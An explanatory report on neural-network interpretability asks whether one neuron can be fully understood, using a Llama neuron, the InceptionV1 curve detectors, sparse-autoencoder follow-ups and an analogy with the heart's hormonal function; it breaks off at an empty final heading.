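# Can a single neuron in a neural network be fully understood?

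## What a neuron is and what it would mean to understand one

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers and outputs a single number, which is passed to neurons in later layers. Engineers choose how many neurons a network has and how they connect, but training, which automatically adjusts the network using large amounts of data, determines what each neuron responds to. To find out, researchers run the trained network on many inputs, note which ones produce the highest output from a given neuron, and summarize what those inputs have in common in a short label, such as "curve detector" or "days of the week".

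Neuron 10,436 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model from Meta, has a label of this kind: "year format", with 2017 and 1797 as examples, "in contexts discussing US presidents or historical timelines". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) came across the same neuron while studying arithmetic in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They gave the model 10,000 addition problems, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer. This one contributed when the sum ended in 7. In 99% of pairs made up of one problem whose answer ends in 7 and one whose answer does not, the neuron's estimated contribution was larger for the first.

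The label seems only partly right. It fits the neuron's strong firing on years in historical text, but it doesn't account for 38 + 19, which has nothing to do with presidents or timelines. Both example years end in 7, as does the sum, 57, so the neuron may fire wherever a number ending in 7 is about to come. Pages about history may just have supplied the most striking cases. This is a guess, and checking it would take more than the label. Whether anyone could settle the question completely depends on what a neuron is and what "completely" means.

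### The neuron as a formula

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number, its weight, adds up the products, adds one more fixed number, the bias, and passes the total through a simple function:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the bias. The activation is the output. A common choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a toy example with the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and no bias. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, which add up to 0.666. ReLU leaves this total unchanged, and the neuron fires because its activation is above zero. With a bias of −1, the total would be −0.334, ReLU would turn it into zero, and the neuron would not fire. For some purposes, researchers count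 a neuron as firing only when its activation exceeds a stated threshold above zero.

An image network applies the same set of weights at every position in the picture, producing a map with one activation per position. Researchers call this map a channel. Some use "neuron" for a single position in the map, but this report uses the more common definition, in which the whole channel is one neuron. A curve detector is therefore one neuron that can fire at the top left of a photograph but not at the bottom right.

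Language models such as Llama are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token from layer to layer, a running total to which every component adds its output. The neurons sit in the MLP blocks, short for multilayer perceptron, one in each layer. In the classic design, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, the block computes

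output = W₂ f(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the list of numbers for the current token. Each row of the matrix W₁, with its entry in b₁, belongs to one neuron and determines when it fires. The matching column of W₂ holds what that neuron adds to the running total when it does. The running total is also a list of numbers, but its entries do not count as neurons. One could rotate its axes, and the weights to match, without changing what the network computes, so no single entry has a special standing. Inside the MLP block the function f acts on each neuron separately, and that gives the individual neuron at least some claim to be a natural unit.

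Llama uses a variant with a gate. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives its formula as SiLU(u) × v, where u and v are two different weighted sums of the same inputs and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If u is 2 and v is −1.5, SiLU(2) is about 1.76 and the activation is about −2.64. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active in either a positive or a negative direction, and Choi and colleagues label each direction separately. For neuron 10,436, the label about years belongs to the negative direction, and the label for the positive direction begins "References to days of the week".

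### How a neuron gets its label

The usual way to explain a neuron starts with its top examples, the inputs in a dataset on which its activation is highest. A person can look for what these examples have in common when studying a single neuron, but Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), so another language model does the work. This approach goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2.

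Choi and colleagues refined the method and produced the labels for Llama, including the one about years. They ran the model on a large body of chat conversations and web pages and kept the excerpts with the most extreme activations for each neuron. They then showed a language model 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the strongly activating tokens marked, and had it propose a phrase. They repeated this to get 25 candidates. Another model, the simulator, used each candidate to predict the neuron's activation on every token of excerpts that had not been used to write it. The label was the candidate with the highest simulation score, which is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. For one neuron in the last layer, an early round of candidates ranged from "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, to a list of word fragments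 such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. The process cost about five cents per neuron.

A label made in this way is based almost entirely on the neuron's strongest activations. All the excerpts used to write it were top examples, as were 20 of every 25 used to score it. The other 5 were chosen at random to penalise phrases that are too broad. Choi and colleagues point out that a neuron sometimes matters to the model's behaviour at more moderate activations, which the label may not cover. Something like that may have happened with neuron 10,436, if sums ending in 7 activate it less strongly than years do.

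*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes two ways to read a phrase that explains a neuron. The first is that the neuron fires on all inputs that fit the phrase and only on those. The second is that the neuron plays a causal part in how the network handles the concept. Testing the second requires an intervention, in which researchers set the neuron's activation by hand and observe how the output changes. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the neuron does, rather than just sounding plausible.

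Two numbers measure how close a phrase comes to describing all and only the inputs on which a neuron fires. Suppose 100 inputs in a dataset fit the phrase, the neuron fires on 200 inputs, and 80 inputs are in both groups. The phrase's precision is the share of fitting inputs on which the neuron fires, 80 out of 100. Its recall is the share of firing inputs that fit, 80 out of 200. A phrase can score well on one and badly on the other, so researchers often report a combined score that is high only when both are high. One such score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (0.53 here). Another is intersection over union (IoU), the number of inputs in both groups divided by the number in at least one (80 out of 220, or 0.36).

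### Features that do not line up with neurons

Labelling neurons makes most sense if each neuron represents one feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents. But a feature may not have its own neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. For example, a feature might be 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weight is on that neuron.

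A polysemantic neuron fires for several unrelated kinds of input. In the standard example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats such neurons as widespread in language models, and a single phrase can hardly describe one adequately.

Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, though the features then interfere with each other a little. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models.

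If superposition is real, one way to try to undo it is with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features drawn from a much larger set, and researchers can then label those features as they label neurons. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the public collection for two of Google's Gemma 2 models would need tens of millions of labels.

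### Four meanings of "fully understood"

Fully understanding a neuron could mean knowing its formula, predicting its activations, explaining the mechanism that produces them, or knowing how they affect the rest of the network.

Anyone with the network's weights has the formula, which is exact and has no exceptions. For neuron 10,436, it consists of two long lists of weights applied to numbers computed by all the layers below, and it contains no reference to years or sevens. Someone with only the formula would have to run the network on a text to learn how the neuron responds, and the result wouldn't help them predict its response to the next text. If having the formula counted as understanding the neuron, the question would have a trivial answer and labels would be unnecessary.

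Prediction means having a short description from which a person could tell the neuron's activation on any input, including kinds that nobody thought to sample. Most labels are meant to provide this. The description has to be short because a table of every possible input and its activation would predict perfectly without explaining anything. OpenAI noted that such a description might not exist, because the neuron might respond to too many distinct things or to one thing that people have no word for. OpenAI's explanations also captured only a correlation in the sampled text, so even a high-scoring one could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

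Knowing a neuron's mechanism means being able to read from the weights how it comes to fire. Olah and colleagues found that the weights connecting a curve detector to simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer themselves lie along a curve, so they show how the neuron assembles its shape. A label doesn't explain this, and Choi and colleagues say that their descriptions cover "the what, not the how". In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe a stricter standard, not yet widely adopted, that requires the complete causal path from the network's input to its output. Even a perfect account of how one neuron computes its activation would cover only part of that path.

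A neuron's effect is what its firing does to later layers and to the output. Two neurons can fire on exactly the same inputs but have different effects. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or add one to a count of sentences. The label "fires on full stops" would fit either equally well. Arora and colleagues found a real case in Llama, where a neuron was labelled as firing on the word "is" in connection with state capitals. They asked the model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and scaled the neuron's activation to between zero and twice its normal value. For more than half of the questions, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. The intervention showed that the neuron helps to produce the name of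 a capital, whereas the label only gives the word on which it fires.

The formula is known from the start, but knowing one of the other things does not give us the rest. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal case, a neuron that activates strongly on the word "blue" and hardly at all elsewhere. Changing its activation by hand moves the output towards or away from blue things. We could predict when such a neuron activates and know its effect, yet still not know the mechanism. Neuron 10,436 is far from that ideal. Its label predicts some of its behaviour in historical text but does not cover its role in addition, and the arithmetic experiment estimates its effect on only one narrow task.

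Researchers disagree about how fully a neuron can be understood. Olah and colleagues, who describe spending thousands of hours on individual neurons, hold that patient study can explain a typical neuron or, failing that, a direction (a weighted combination of several neurons). Another view is that understanding a neuron is a matter of degree, as with the liver, which physiologists know a great deal about but have never claimed to understand completely. Some critics hold that the neuron is the wrong thing to explain, because the network's features are spread over many neurons and any one neuron takes part in many features.

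## The case that a neuron can be understood: curve detectors

The best evidence that patient study can explain a neuron comes from ten neurons in InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers built in 2014 to recognise what a photograph shows. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and their colleagues at OpenAI spent months studying them and published their findings in 2020 and 2021. The neurons are in layer 3b, only a few layers above the pixels. Each fires on curved lines and boundaries that have a radius of around 60 pixels and face a particular way. One neuron might fire on arcs that open downwards and another on arcs that open to the left. The team concentrated on 3b:379 (neuron number 379 in layer 3b) because some of the experiments took a lot of manual work.

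The researchers chose curves for several reasons. Most researchers agree that the first layers of an image network contain edge detectors, but many doubt that later neurons respond to anything as meaningful as an ear or a car. A curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and a person can trace every connection from these neurons back to the pixels. Google trained the network only to name the contents of photographs, not to detect curves. If curve detectors formed anyway, other meaningful neurons may have too.

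### Four claims and seven arguments

It is easy to show that when one of these neurons fires strongly, there is reliably a curve in the image. The team set out to defend four stronger claims. Causality means that the curve itself makes the neuron fire, rather than something that often accompanies curves, such as a clock face. Generality means that the neuron responds to curves of many radii, colours, textures and levels of brightness. Purity means that nothing unrelated to curves makes the neuron fire in a way that matters to the network. Family means that the layer's curve neurons together cover every orientation.

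Olah and colleagues put forward seven arguments for calling these neurons curve detectors. Each supports some of the claims more than others.

| Argument | What the researchers did | Claims it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimised an image until it made the neuron fire as strongly as possible | Causality, purity |
| Dataset examples | Looked at photographs that activate the neuron to different degrees | Purity |
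| Synthetic examples | Drew curves of varying orientation, curvature and background | Generality |
| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs and compared the responses of neighbouring curve neurons | Family |
| Feature implementation | Read from the weights how the neuron computes its activation | Causality, purity |
| Feature use | Checked which later neurons use its output, and how | Purity |
| Handwritten circuit | Set the weights of a replacement by hand and compared it with the original | Generality (for shape), family |

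The last three arguments use the network's weights. They relate less closely to the four claims because they mainly concern the neuron's mechanism and its effect on later layers, which the claims hardly cover.

### The image that excites the neuron most

Feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. For the curve neurons this always produced curves, even when the team added a term that rewarded variety. A neuron that responded about equally to two unrelated things should have produced both. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah argued that the method separates correlation from causation, since everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron fire.

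The method has since met serious criticism. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, each of which stands for one known category. They compared how the network processes a category's visualization with how it processes real photographs of that category. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the two had about as little in common as photographs of different categories, such as cats and airplanes. An optimised cat image excites the cat neuron, but apparently along a different path through the network than photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong assumptions about a function, knowing where its highest and lowest values lie cannot guarantee better predictions of its other values than always guessing the midpoint.

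Their experiment did not test the visualizations of neurons in layer 3b, where the route from the pixels is much shorter and there is probably less room for two different routes. The proof, however, applies to any neuron. A visualization shows that a curve is enough to make 3b:379 fire very strongly, but not what makes it fire weakly. Cammarata and his colleagues themselves pointed out that a neuron could respond to messy versions of its ideal image and also, at low activations, to a second kind of image. They used photographs to find out.

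### How 3b:379 responds to photographs

3b:379 fires in 11% of cases on ImageNet, the collection of photographs that Google used to train the network. Its total before the ReLU averages about −200, so a typical piece of a photograph leaves it far below zero, which it must exceed to fire. Positive activations become exponentially rarer as they get stronger.

The team sampled photographs from the whole range. The highest activations came from clear curves in the right orientation, and the low positive ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Totals near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative totals came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's best orientation. One would expect this gradual decline if the neuron measures how closely an image resembles a particular curve, and a second, unrelated trigger at low activations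 would have interrupted it.

But many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most are of clocks, so it could conceivably be a clock detector. The team used attribution to see which part of each photograph was responsible. A neuron's total before the ReLU is a weighted sum, so each earlier neuron's share of it is that neuron's activation times the connecting weight. The team calculated these shares for every neuron and position in the layer below, 3a, and used feature visualization to turn them into pictures. The pictures showed that the curves in the photographs were making the neuron fire. The shares are slightly inexact because, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge, curve neurons receive their input through a narrow intermediate step with its own ReLU, which the combined weights ignore.

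Next, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The team had drawn the same number of images at random from each 100-unit band of activation, so that rare strong activations were as well represented as common weak ones. He sorted the images into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves (more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation), and unrelated images. The groups separated cleanly by activation, but he had labelled many of the images that activated the neuron as neither curves nor imperfect curves.

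When the team took into account how common each activation level is, strong activations were such a small fraction of the total that they vanished from the graph, and most of the images counted as curves seemed to fall where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. The team attributes this at least partly to labelling error and the rarity of clear curves. Suppose one image in 1,000 contains a clear curve, and a labeller wrongly marks one in 100 of the others as a curve. The mistakes would outnumber the real curves by about ten to one, and the neuron would seem to miss nearly all curves even if it missed none. For this reason the team published no precision and recall figures.

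They instead asked how much each activation level adds to the neuron's average output. This contribution to expected value is the activation multiplied by its probability. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 in 890 cases, 10 in 100 cases, and 200 in 10 cases. The weak activations add up to 1,000 and the strong ones to 2,000, so the strong activations supply two-thirds of the output while occurring in 1% of cases. Later neurons multiply this output by their weights, so the measure roughly shows how much each activation level influences the network. It may still understate the importance of strong activations, because some later steps pass on only the highest value in an area.

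By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379. The team attributes the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Some evidence supports this explanation. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could not always tell a faint curve from an illusion. The team also applied attribution to images without an obvious curve and found a subtle one in many of them.

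Straight edges and corners could also account for part of the 45%. They make the neuron fire weakly, and a labeller would correctly label them as containing no curve. The team considers these responses a natural extension of the way the neuron detects curves, and therefore compatible with purity. That seems fair, but someone who knew the neuron only as a "curve detector" wouldn't expect them.

There could also be a second, unidentified cause. Attribution would not easily reveal it, because its pictures are built from what earlier neurons respond to, and the earlier neurons with the largest weights are curve and line detectors. Almost anything that made 3b:379 fire might therefore look like pieces of a curve in these pictures. An independent labeller would have been a better check than one of the study's authors, who had spent months looking at curves.

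### Drawn curves

Clear curves are too rare in photographs for systematic tests, so the team drew their own, a method borrowed from research on biological vision. The best of these simple drawings drove curve neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on photographs, and had much the same orientation and curvature as the feature visualizations. Filling in the shapes or changing their colour made little difference. These results are strong evidence for generality, and they also support causality. If 3b:379 depended on clock faces or wheels, a bare arc should not have activated it so strongly.

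The neuron responds to curves with a wide range of radii. It even fires somewhat on straight edges, which are curves with an infinite radius, if they lie within a narrow band of orientations. To test whether it responds to any shape that points the right way, the team drew angles. Activation was highest where the angle came closest to the neuron's curve. They then rounded off the corner in stages, and the highest activation rose at each stage. The shape therefore matters, although orientation alone has some effect.

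In the joint tuning experiment, which again used photographs, the team rotated images that made one curve neuron fire. The neuron's response followed a bell shape around its best orientation. As it fell, the next neuron's response rose, so that together the neurons covered all orientations. A separate plot, which arranged the neurons' responses around a circle by orientation, had two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team explained this partly by pointing to the network's "double curve" neurons, which help to fill the gaps. These neurons respond to curves in two different orientations, so not every neuron that detects curves has a single preferred orientation.

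The drawings also showed that changes in orientation or curvature that a person would barely notice could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The team had varied only these two properties, and they suspected that unrestricted changes to the pixels would have worse effects. They found the same sensitivity in other families of neurons, as early as the second layer. Someone who knows that 3b:379 responds to arcs at a certain angle can predict the broad pattern of its activations, but cannot reliably predict how strongly it will fire on a given drawing.

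### Reading the weights and rewriting them

The weights that link a curve neuron in layer 3b to a simpler curve detector in layer 3a lie along a curve on a five-by-five grid. They are positive if the two neurons have the same orientation and negative if they have opposite orientations. The pattern rotates from one curve neuron to the next. The weights therefore show that the neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point along an arc and subtracts evidence for pieces that bend the other way.

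In the next layer, neurons that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the output of the curve neurons in the expected way. This matters for purity because, if the curve neurons also carried a second important signal, other neurons ought to use that signal.

Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights to suggest a second cause of firing. However, they say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. They think the seven arguments together don't fully rule out a curve neuron firing on something other than curves, but conclude that any images that cause this must be rare or produce weaker activations.

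In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of curve detectors by building their own. One of them started with an empty network and set the weights by hand without consulting the original. Edge filters feed into short-line detectors, which feed into detectors for longer lines and small curves, which feed into the final curve neurons. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but its symmetry cuts the amount to understand about fiftyfold, because a person who understands the connections for one orientation can rotate them to get the others. On drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the handmade neurons responded much like the original ones.

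In the interview, Olah called this "a very high standard for understanding systems" and said that researchers could splice such a replacement into the original network. He said of these small parts that "we can sort of fully understand them".

The "sort of" is needed because the handmade neurons do not cope with changes of colour and texture as the natural ones do. They reproduce the geometry of curve detection but leave out much of what makes the originals general. Perhaps some of the small, unexplained weights handle colour and texture. If so, an account of the neuron that ignores them misses a part of the mechanism that matters on real photographs. Even so, a rough description would hardly have been enough to write a working substitute for the geometry. The handmade neurons are therefore much better evidence about the mechanism than a label or a set of top examples.

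### What the months of work left open

The team had expected to spend a week on the curve family. After months of work, they thought a complete investigation would take a book. They did not see this as a bad sign for the larger project of explaining whole networks, because in their experience the main function of a neuron family is usually clear at a glance from visualizations and photographs. They had understood the basics of the curve neurons when they first looked at them, and spent the months working out the details.

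Curve neurons fire more when small lines stick out at right angles from the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and the reason remains unknown. The team considered several explanations, but none stood out as the best. One is that many curves in the modern world have such lines, including wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim. The lines might also help the network detect fur, or provide contrast with the curve. Or the effect might have no use and be a side effect of a convenient way to wire a curve detector. The effect is weak and can be predicted without being explained, but the possible link with fur shows how hard it is to be sure that a neuron has only one function.

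The next layer contains a neuron, 4a:406, whose label is in doubt. At first it seems to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. Photographs suggest that it fires on the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, which would make it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. That would explain the extra responses, which look like noise if the neuron is a curve detector. The team prefers this description but says that the choice is a judgement call, since the network is moving from abstract shapes to objects at about this point.

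### From ten neurons to others

The ten neurons, which were not picked at random, are in one of the easiest parts of the network to study, and they form a family in which understanding one member helps to explain the rest. Olah's team sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into groups, but spent only a few minutes on many of them. Many neurons in layer 3b are hard to describe simply, such as those that seem to be partway to detecting animal body parts but also respond to many other things.

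Olah and colleagues give two more examples to show that curves are not a special case. High-low frequency detectors fire where there is fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Nobody had predicted these neurons, and all seven arguments can be adapted to them. The other example is a neuron that fires on dog heads facing either way. Some of the tests take a lot of work for this neuron, because drawing a dog's head from different angles requires a 3D model. Olah and colleagues think the arguments from weights remain practical for such neurons, but they concede that this does not work for every neuron, since InceptionV1 also contains polysemantic ones, such as the one for cats and cars.

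InceptionV1 is also old and small. The curve circuit has 50,000 weights, and in 2021 it was probably the largest circuit that anyone had understood carefully. The biggest language models already had hundreds of billions of weights by then. Curve detectors do appear in other image networks of the same general kind, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, though Olah and colleagues called their evidence for this anecdotal.

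More recent evidence comes from vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes curve detectors in the second layer of one. Each responds to curves at a specific angle, and together they cover the full circle, much as in InceptionV1. But the researchers found them among the features of a sparse autoencoder, not among the neurons. In a blind comparison, people rated the features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer. Curve detection therefore seems to be common across networks, but only some may have a separate neuron for each orientation.

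### The missing curve detectors

The gaps in the circle suggested that even InceptionV1 might not have a separate neuron for each curve feature. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing features with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct the activations of the layer 3b branch where the curve neurons are concentrated, using eight times as many features as there were neurons. Gorton then tested these features on the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata's team had used. Some closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to curves at orientations for which the original study had found no neuron.

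The autoencoder also represented one of the double curve neurons, 3b:359, mainly through three features: one for each of its two curves, and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a flaw in the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on the number and size of active features. The double feature shrank and the two single ones grew, as one would expect if the network stores two separate curves and the neuron mixes them.

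Gorton calls this a very early report, based on examples rather than a systematic survey. Still, some features match the known neurons well, which supports the existing description of those neurons, perhaps including 3b:379. But the new features count against the family claim if "family" means that the known curve neurons cover every orientation by themselves. Even researchers who carefully examined each neuron in the layer would have missed these features, because each one exists only as a combination of neurons.

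Even the curve features that resemble single neurons may also involve other neurons. Gorton assumed that each feature would be confined to one branch of the layer, but later found that this was wrong. Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in one branch, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in its branch. Some of the layer's information about curves therefore seems to lie in neurons that wouldn't be classed as curve detectors.

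A follow-up, Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), recovered the curve family automatically. Gorton trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder on the layer's responses to each photograph in 16 rotations, with and without mirroring. The resulting features fell into groups that largely matched the families Olah's team had assembled by hand. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a feature for straight lines did so after half a turn, as curves and lines themselves do. So the family is real, though Gorton found it among features rather than neurons and remarks that researchers no longer favour analysing individual neurons.

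Gorton also mentions evidence that the curve features form a manifold, a continuous range of orientations with no natural division into separate detectors. If so, the number of missing detectors would not mean much. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that in other networks a sparse autoencoder (SAE) tends to divide a continuous range among several features. Its example is temperature, with one feature for cold weather at one end of the range and another for extreme heat at the other. If curves work the same way, a larger autoencoder might find still more "missing" detectors without revealing anything new in the network. Neuron 3b:379 would still respond to curves around a certain angle, but that angle would be one point on a circle that the layer represents as a whole, and many of the other points would have no single neuron that detects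 them.

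## The comparison with organs

Gaps like those in the account of 3b:379 are normal in physiology. People knew that the heart pumps blood long before anyone could explain how its cells contract. Even now, nobody has described every cell in a heart, but people don't doubt that it pumps blood. On the middle view of neurons, the statement that 3b:379 detects curves is the same kind of knowledge. It can be true and useful while leaving a good deal out, and the work of explaining the neuron may never be finished.

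### The heart's second job

Physiologists knew for centuries that the heart pumps blood before they learned that it also releases a hormone. From the 1960s, electron microscopes showed that muscle cells in the atria, the heart's upper chambers, contain storage granules like those in cells that make hormones. According to *The heart as an endocrine organ*, the purpose of these granules was unknown for two decades. Then de Bold and colleagues (1981), in *A rapid and potent natriuretic response to intravenous injection of atrial myocardial extract*, injected ground-up heart muscle into rats. Rats given atrial muscle excreted at least 30 times as much sodium and chloride and about ten times as much urine, and their blood pressure fell, according to a summary in *Emerging pathways of communication between the heart and non-cardiac organs*. Two years later, researchers isolated the hormone responsible,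 atrial natriuretic peptide.

The heart releases this hormone when the atria stretch, usually because blood volume has risen. According to *Beyond the pump*, the kidneys then excrete more salt and water, the blood vessels widen, and blood pressure drops.

The discovery explained the granules, and doctors now measure heart hormones in the blood to help diagnose heart failure. It also showed that "the heart is a pump" is an incomplete description. What physiologists knew about chambers, valves and heartbeats was still true, and only the claim that the heart does nothing except pump turned out to be false.

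People can read a neuron's label with the same confusion between "it does this" and "it does only this". Evidence that 3b:379 fires on curves supports the first claim, and finding a second job for the neuron would not weaken that evidence. But it could overturn the claim that the neuron is pure, which means that it does only this.

For twenty years, researchers could see the granules, which did not fit the account of the heart as a pump. The closest equivalent in 3b:379 is probably the many small weights whose role Olah's team could not explain. These weights may be harmless leftovers of training, but the granules show that an unexplained part can have a function nobody has thought of. *Biochemistry of the Endocrine Heart* mentions other peptides from heart cells that may have unrecognised roles.

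### Which effects count as functions

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but hardly anyone would call the sound its function. Philosophers have two well-known explanations for this difference, and the two have different implications for what there is to know about a neuron.

Larry Wright argued in "Functions" (1973) that a part's function is the effect it produces that explains why the part is there. The heart's function is to pump blood, since animals have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive. Hearts also thump, but thumping isn't their function because it doesn't explain why animals have hearts.

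Robert Cummins, in "Functional Analysis" (1975), defined a part's function as its contribution to something the whole system can do, regardless of the part's history. The heart functions as a pump relative to the body's ability to deliver oxygen, but another of its effects may count as its function relative to a different ability. Its thumping, for example, contributes to the body's ability to reveal a faulty valve to a doctor with a stethoscope. Many philosophers object that this definition counts too many effects as functions. Cummins answered that an analysis is worth having only when the parts do much simpler things than the whole, and things of a different kind, so that the way they are organised is an important part of the explanation.

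Wright's account needs some adjustment before it fits a neuron. Engineers decide how many neurons a network has before training begins, so detecting curves is not the reason 3b:379 exists. But training does explain why it responds to curves. The weights start random. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's errors on a batch of examples, and moves the weight in the direction that reduces them. The neuron's present weights are therefore partly the result of what its earlier weights did, somewhat as an animal's heart is the result of what its ancestors' hearts did. If the response to curves grew because it helped the network name photographs, detecting curves is the neuron's function in Wright's sense.

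Direct evidence for this would have to come from the training run, for instance from copies of the network saved during training. The studies of 3b:379 examined only the finished network. Similar neurons in separately trained networks suggest that detecting curves is useful, but that is indirect evidence.

Cummins's account concerns only the finished network, so it fits most interpretability research better. The weights show that neurons for circles and spirals use the output of 3b:379, which is enough to give that neuron a function relative to the network's ability to recognise round things.

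The two accounts can disagree about the function of neuron 10,436, the Llama neuron with a label about years. Suppose that training on historical text shaped its weights, and that the parts of the model that do addition later came to rely on it. For Cummins, helping with sums that end in 7 would be one of its functions, relative to the ability to add. For Wright, it would depend on whether this help shaped or preserved the neuron's weights, which nobody seems to have checked.

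This difference affects what "fully" means. On Wright's account, a neuron's history determines its functions, so a complete list exists even if nobody can draw it up. On Cummins's account, the list grows whenever someone picks out another ability of the network to which the neuron contributes. One could then fully understand what a neuron contributes to addition, for example, without fully understanding the neuron. The middle position fits Cummins's account better.

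### Neurons as veins

Some of the researchers who studied curve detectors have made another comparison between networks and bodies, in which the neuron is much less important. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) called work on individual neurons and their connections the study of "tiny little veins" and wondered whether a network also has something like a heart or a respiratory system.

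One proposed counterpart to an organ is the branch. Some networks split a layer into parallel branches that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, split its first layers this way to spread the work over two processors. Its designers noticed that black-and-white edge filters had formed in one branch and colour detectors in the other, though nobody had planned this.

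Voss and colleagues found the same thing deeper in InceptionV1. All 30 curve-related neurons in layer 3b, including 3b:379, are in its smallest main branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If neurons were distributed at random, the chance of this would be less than one in 10²⁰. In the layer below, all nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white are in a branch with 32 of that layer's 256 neurons.

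Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop makes these branches specialise. Once the first part of a branch happens to produce pieces of curves, the next part does best by building things out of curves, which makes more pieces of curves useful. These branches also use larger filters than their neighbours, which might suit certain features. But the two layers are adjacent and contain fairly similar features, so if filter size were the whole explanation, curves should also have gathered in the lower layer's branch and colour in the upper one's.

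They also looked for the pattern in networks whose first layers have no branches. They analysed the sizes of the weights between the first two layers to find the main way neurons differ in their connections. The biggest difference was between colour neurons and black-and-white ones, the same division as in AlexNet. So branches may only reveal a grouping that would exist without them. In a comment published with the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes said they found it striking that specialisation appeared without any branch-specific rules. They said many neuroscientists would expect each area of the brain's cortex to need its own developmental mechanism.

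A branch is still only loosely like an organ. The branch with the curve neurons also contains a disproportionate number of detectors for boundaries, eyes and fur, and Gorton later found curve features outside it too. Calling it "the curve branch" would describe it only partially, as calling 3b:379 a curve detector does.

Voss's version of the comparison is a problem for anyone who uses organs to defend the study of neurons. We can know what a large part of the body, such as the heart, does while knowing little about its cells. For networks, this could equally be a reason to skip the neurons and look for larger structures.

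Olah answered this in a 2024 interview, published in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He said that if the close study of networks succeeds, it will be a kind of microbiology, whereas "we want something more like anatomy". He thinks researchers cannot study the anatomy directly, mainly because of superposition, in which features are spread over many neurons. This makes the larger structures hard to see until researchers have separated the small pieces correctly and worked out how they connect. The small pieces he has in mind are features, which are only sometimes single neurons.

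Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, compares his field to biology to lower expectations. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that interpretability is "trying to be the biology of AI". Training and evolution both produce intricate things through many small improvements, and nothing in either process pushes the result to be easy for people to understand. Nanda said biology has no laws as tidy as those of physics but has still been enormously fruitful. He acknowledged that the structure inside a network may be too complex for anyone to ever fully understand. That is close to the middle position, though he was talking about whole networks, not single neurons.

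### Where a neuron is unlike a heart

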